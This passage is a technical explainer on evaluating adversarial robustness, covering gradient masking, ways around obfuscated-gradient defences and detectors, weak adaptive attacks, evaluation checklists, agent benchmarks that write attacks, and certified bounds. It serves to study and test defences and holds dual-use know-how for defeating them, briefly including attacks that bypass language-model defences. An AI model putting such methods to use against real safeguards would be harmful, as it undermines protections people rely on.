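Gradient masking can let a network survive a whole suite of attacks without being robust. Suppose a defender of the two-value classifier rounds each input value to the nearest tenth before classifying it, with halves rounded up. A tiny change to the input (0.3, 0.5) now has no effect on the scores, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it never changes the input.

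Yet the rounding has made the classifier less robust under L2. The perturbation (0.05, 0.15) gives (0.35, 0.65), which rounds to (0.4, 0.7) and puts class B ahead by 0.1. This perturbation has length 0.158, whereas the nearest error was 0.2 away before the defender added rounding.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three forms of masking that result from a defence's design, and a way around each:

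- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because a step such as rounding has no useful derivative. The attacker runs the defended network unchanged but uses a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient.
- Stochastic gradients vary because the defence makes random changes to the image or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over several random draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence repeats a calculation many times, for example to clean up an image before classifying it. The attacker searches over a different variable, chosen so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

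On the rounded classifier, the first remedy computes the gradient of the loss as if rounding changed nothing. The gradient is again (−3, −4), and a search in the opposite direction first succeeds at a length of about 0.19.

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, all of which argued for white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely, cutting accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and one partially, leaving 55% accuracy. The other two defenses used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not push their accuracy below the published claims.

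One of the six was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack with an L∞ limit of 0.031, about 8/255. But adversarial examples made on a different network lowered the accuracy to 67%. An attacker who knows the defended network should do at least as well, so the inventors' white-box attack must have missed some adversarial examples that fool the network.

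Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 30% by using a smooth approximation of the encoding. A network adversarially trained without the encoding kept about 50% accuracy, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. They blame the weak attack used in training, which had not prepared the network for a stronger one.

### Detecting altered images

Some defences try to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their inventors believed, even against an attack that ignored the detector. When the attack also targeted the detector, five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

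One method trains a second network to tell altered images from ordinary ones. On MNIST, it caught 98% of the examples that Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack made without regard to the detector. To get past it, Carlini and Wagner kept the L2 attack and changed what it was attacking. They treated "altered" as an eleventh class, with the logit

(D(x) + 1) · max Z(x)

where D(x) is the detector's score, positive when the image looks suspicious. If the highest ordinary logit is 10, a detector score of 0.2 gives the extra class a logit of 12, so it wins. A score of −0.2 gives it 8, so it loses. As long as the highest ordinary logit is positive, an image that reaches the target class in this combined classifier also gets past the detector.

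The attack succeeded on every image, with a mean L2 distance of 2.31, compared with 2.05 without a detector. On CIFAR-10, the distance increased by less than 5%. Carlini and Wagner chose the formula because it is mostly linear, which lets a single weight c work throughout the search. They found that a more obvious loss often made a detector look much more robust than it was.

### Adaptive attacks that were too weak

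An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. In 2017, hardly any papers on new defences tested them this way. By 2020 nearly all did, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they examined to well below the published figures, and that of most to the level of a baseline model. The inventors of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

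Nearly all of the thirteen papers included adaptive attacks. Some reused an attack written for an older defence without adjusting it to the new one, and others left out part of the defence or added unnecessary terms to the loss. In several cases, the loss was a poor measure of an attack's success, so even a perfect optimiser could have returned an attack that failed.

The last fault is easy to reproduce. Suppose an attacker must fool both a classifier and a detector, and minimises the sum of two numbers: how far the target class's score falls below the highest score of any other class, and how suspicious the image looks to the detector. Both numbers must be zero or less for the attack to succeed.

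| Candidate image | Target trails by | Suspicion | Plain sum | Sum with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | −5 | −4 | 1 |
| Q | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Only Q fools both, but P has the lower plain sum, so a perfect optimiser would return P. Setting negative values to zero before adding, as the margin loss does at κ = 0, gives Q the lower sum.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy suited all thirteen defences. Of the six strategies they list, the most widely useful was to attack the whole defence, or something close to it, and this was relevant to only seven.

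### What the standard checks catch

An evaluator can look for signs that an attack is failing for reasons other than the network's robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) provides a checklist compiled from evaluations that had gone wrong. The table lists six of the checks, with the fault each can reveal and an example of what it can miss.

| What should happen | What it means if it doesn't | What the check can miss |
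|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls to the level of guessing, or to zero, at very large ε | The attack is broken or the gradients are masked | An attack that finds distant errors but not near ones |
| Accuracy never rises as ε grows | The search at the larger limit missed known errors | A search that is equally poor at every limit |
| Doubling the number of steps finds no more errors | The attack stopped too early | An attack that is stuck |
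| Many steps do better than one | The longer attack is stuck in a local minimum | Masking that weakens both |
| Black-box attacks do no better than white-box ones | The gradients are masked | A defence that also disrupts the black-box attacks |
| Random changes find no extra errors | The main attack is missing easy errors | Errors too rare to hit by chance |

The first check works because an attacker with an L∞ limit of 0.5 can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Fox and colleagues' test of vision-language models appears to fail the first two checks.

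The rounded two-value classifier passes some of these checks and fails others. A gradient attack fails at both 100 and 200 steps, so doubling the steps does not expose the fault. ZOO's black-box estimate does not expose it either, because it moves each value by only 0.0001 and the rounding removes the change. However, the gradient attack also fails at very large ε, which does expose the fault. Random search exposes it too, since about 3% of all points within 0.2 of the input are misclassified.

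An image has far more than two values, so random search is much less likely to succeed. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random points for each of about a hundred images. They also report that white-box attacks at an L∞ limit of 8/255 usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though researchers have sometimes needed a million. Randomised defences were the most common kind to defeat black-box attacks in 2019, so they recommend first fixing such a defence's random choices and confirming that the attack then works.

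"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" describes its checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A useless defence can pass every check, and some of the strongest defences of the time had not gone through all of them. Failing a check is therefore more informative than passing one, because a failure usually points to a particular fault in the attack and a pass rules out only that fault.

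### Can a fixed suite replace an adaptive attack?

On ordinary networks with adversarial training, a fixed suite can do nearly as well as the best known attack, as AutoAttack did on the strongest RobustBench networks. But RobustBench excludes the kinds of network most prone to the three forms of masking, so this result comes from the networks on which a fixed suite is most likely to work.

Because a fixed suite's settings are public, a designer can also keep adjusting a defence until it passes, and adding more attacks to the suite won't solve this. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on its test data. If the designer changes the defence after seeing the result, the new version needs a new attack.

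Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", meaning that no fixed procedure suits every defence. An AI agent could avoid this objection by reading each defence's code and writing an attack for it.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents do this. The benchmark has 51 defences taken from research code and 24 that teachers of a self-study course had rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent gets the code, 1,000 images and an L∞ limit, and must return altered images. An attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

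In July 2025, the best combination of agents broke 87% of the course defences but only 37% of the real ones. The best single model reported, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% and 30%. An earlier version of the study, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), shows where its best agent on real code, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, got stuck:

| Stage reached | Real defences, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended network correctly | 31 |
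| Obtain usable gradients | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

The agents failed most often before the attack began, often because they could not convert complicated image-processing code into a usable form. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. So the scores partly measure how well agents handle messy code, which has little to do with whether the defences are robust.

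The models in these tests are far behind today's best, and more recent results suggest that agents have become much better at writing attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and the paper recommends such automated attacks as the minimum that any new defence should withstand. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks could bypass defences for language models. Both results concern language models rather than image classifiers, but they support giving an agent the defence itself instead of relying on a fixed list of attacks.

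### When the suite is too harsh

A suite can also make a defence look worse than it is. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019), by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, trains a network to give low confidence on altered images so that a confidence threshold can reject them. AttackBench includes this network but doesn't let it reject images, and counts any wrong top class as a success for the attacker. The network classifies 89.92% of unaltered images correctly. Cinà and colleagues plot L∞ robustness curves for it that end at about 0.004, or one pixel level out of 255, which suggests that attacks succeed on nearly every image by that point. Its score at the usual 8/255 would then be about zero.

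Scionis and colleagues test the same defence and also define an error by the highest logit alone. A score near zero is correct for a user who needs an answer for every image, but it is too low for a user who can pass doubtful images to a person, because successful rejections count as failures.

Minimum-norm attacks are also poorly suited to this defence because they look for the nearest misclassified image. That image lies on the boundary between two classes, where neither class can have a probability above 50%, so a confidence threshold is likely to reject it.

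Suppose the defender of the original two-value classifier, without rounding, rejects any input whose top class has a probability below 70%. The unaltered input passes because class A has a probability of 73%. The nearest misclassified input is 0.2 away, but its top class has a probability of only about 50%, so the defender rejects it. For an input to pass as class B, B's logit must exceed A's by about 0.85, which takes a perturbation of length 0.37. The Carlini and Wagner attack can find such an input with κ set to 0.85.

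Rejection has moved the nearest harmful error from 0.2 to 0.37. A threshold of 75% would move it to 0.42 but would also reject the unaltered input. Because of this trade-off, Carlini and colleagues recommend a ROC curve, which here would plot the share of adversarial examples rejected against the share of ordinary images rejected at every threshold. The attack should also look for confident errors, because the failure of the ten detectors shows that a defence's results against an attacker unaware of it may be little evidence of robustness.

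### Proof instead of search

A certified lower bound doesn't need the second premise, because its proof covers every permitted perturbation and doesn't depend on how well an attack has performed in the past. In the rounded classifier, class B can catch up only if the rounded values rise by a and b tenths with 3a + 4b at least 10. The smallest combinations that qualify are a = 1 with b = 2, and a = 2 with b = 1. Either takes a perturbation of length 0.158, so there is no closer error. The zero gradient that stopped the attack doesn't affect this proof.

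The images left undecided in the 2026 verification competition give an idea of the remaining gap for real networks. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy under a perfect attack would be at most about 7 points above the proved figure. On the wider version, it would be at most about 14 points above.

Closing even this much of the gap takes a lot of computation. The winning tool's unfinished attempts alone would take almost 35 days if run one after another. The DDN attack needed only seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although on a different network and computer.

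The tool was also tested under favourable conditions. The networks had been trained to make proofs easier, and changes were limited to 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit. A user may therefore have to choose between a proved accuracy of about 66% against very small changes and a similar but unproved accuracy against changes four times as large, which the best network tested by Scionis and colleagues achieved. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues described a wider gap, with the best unproved defences often appearing orders of magnitude more robust than proved ones.

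Proofs of robustness usually cover only a specific set of images. If a network is verified on the CIFAR-10 test set, that doesn't guarantee it is robust on a new image, and someone would have to run the verifier again to check.
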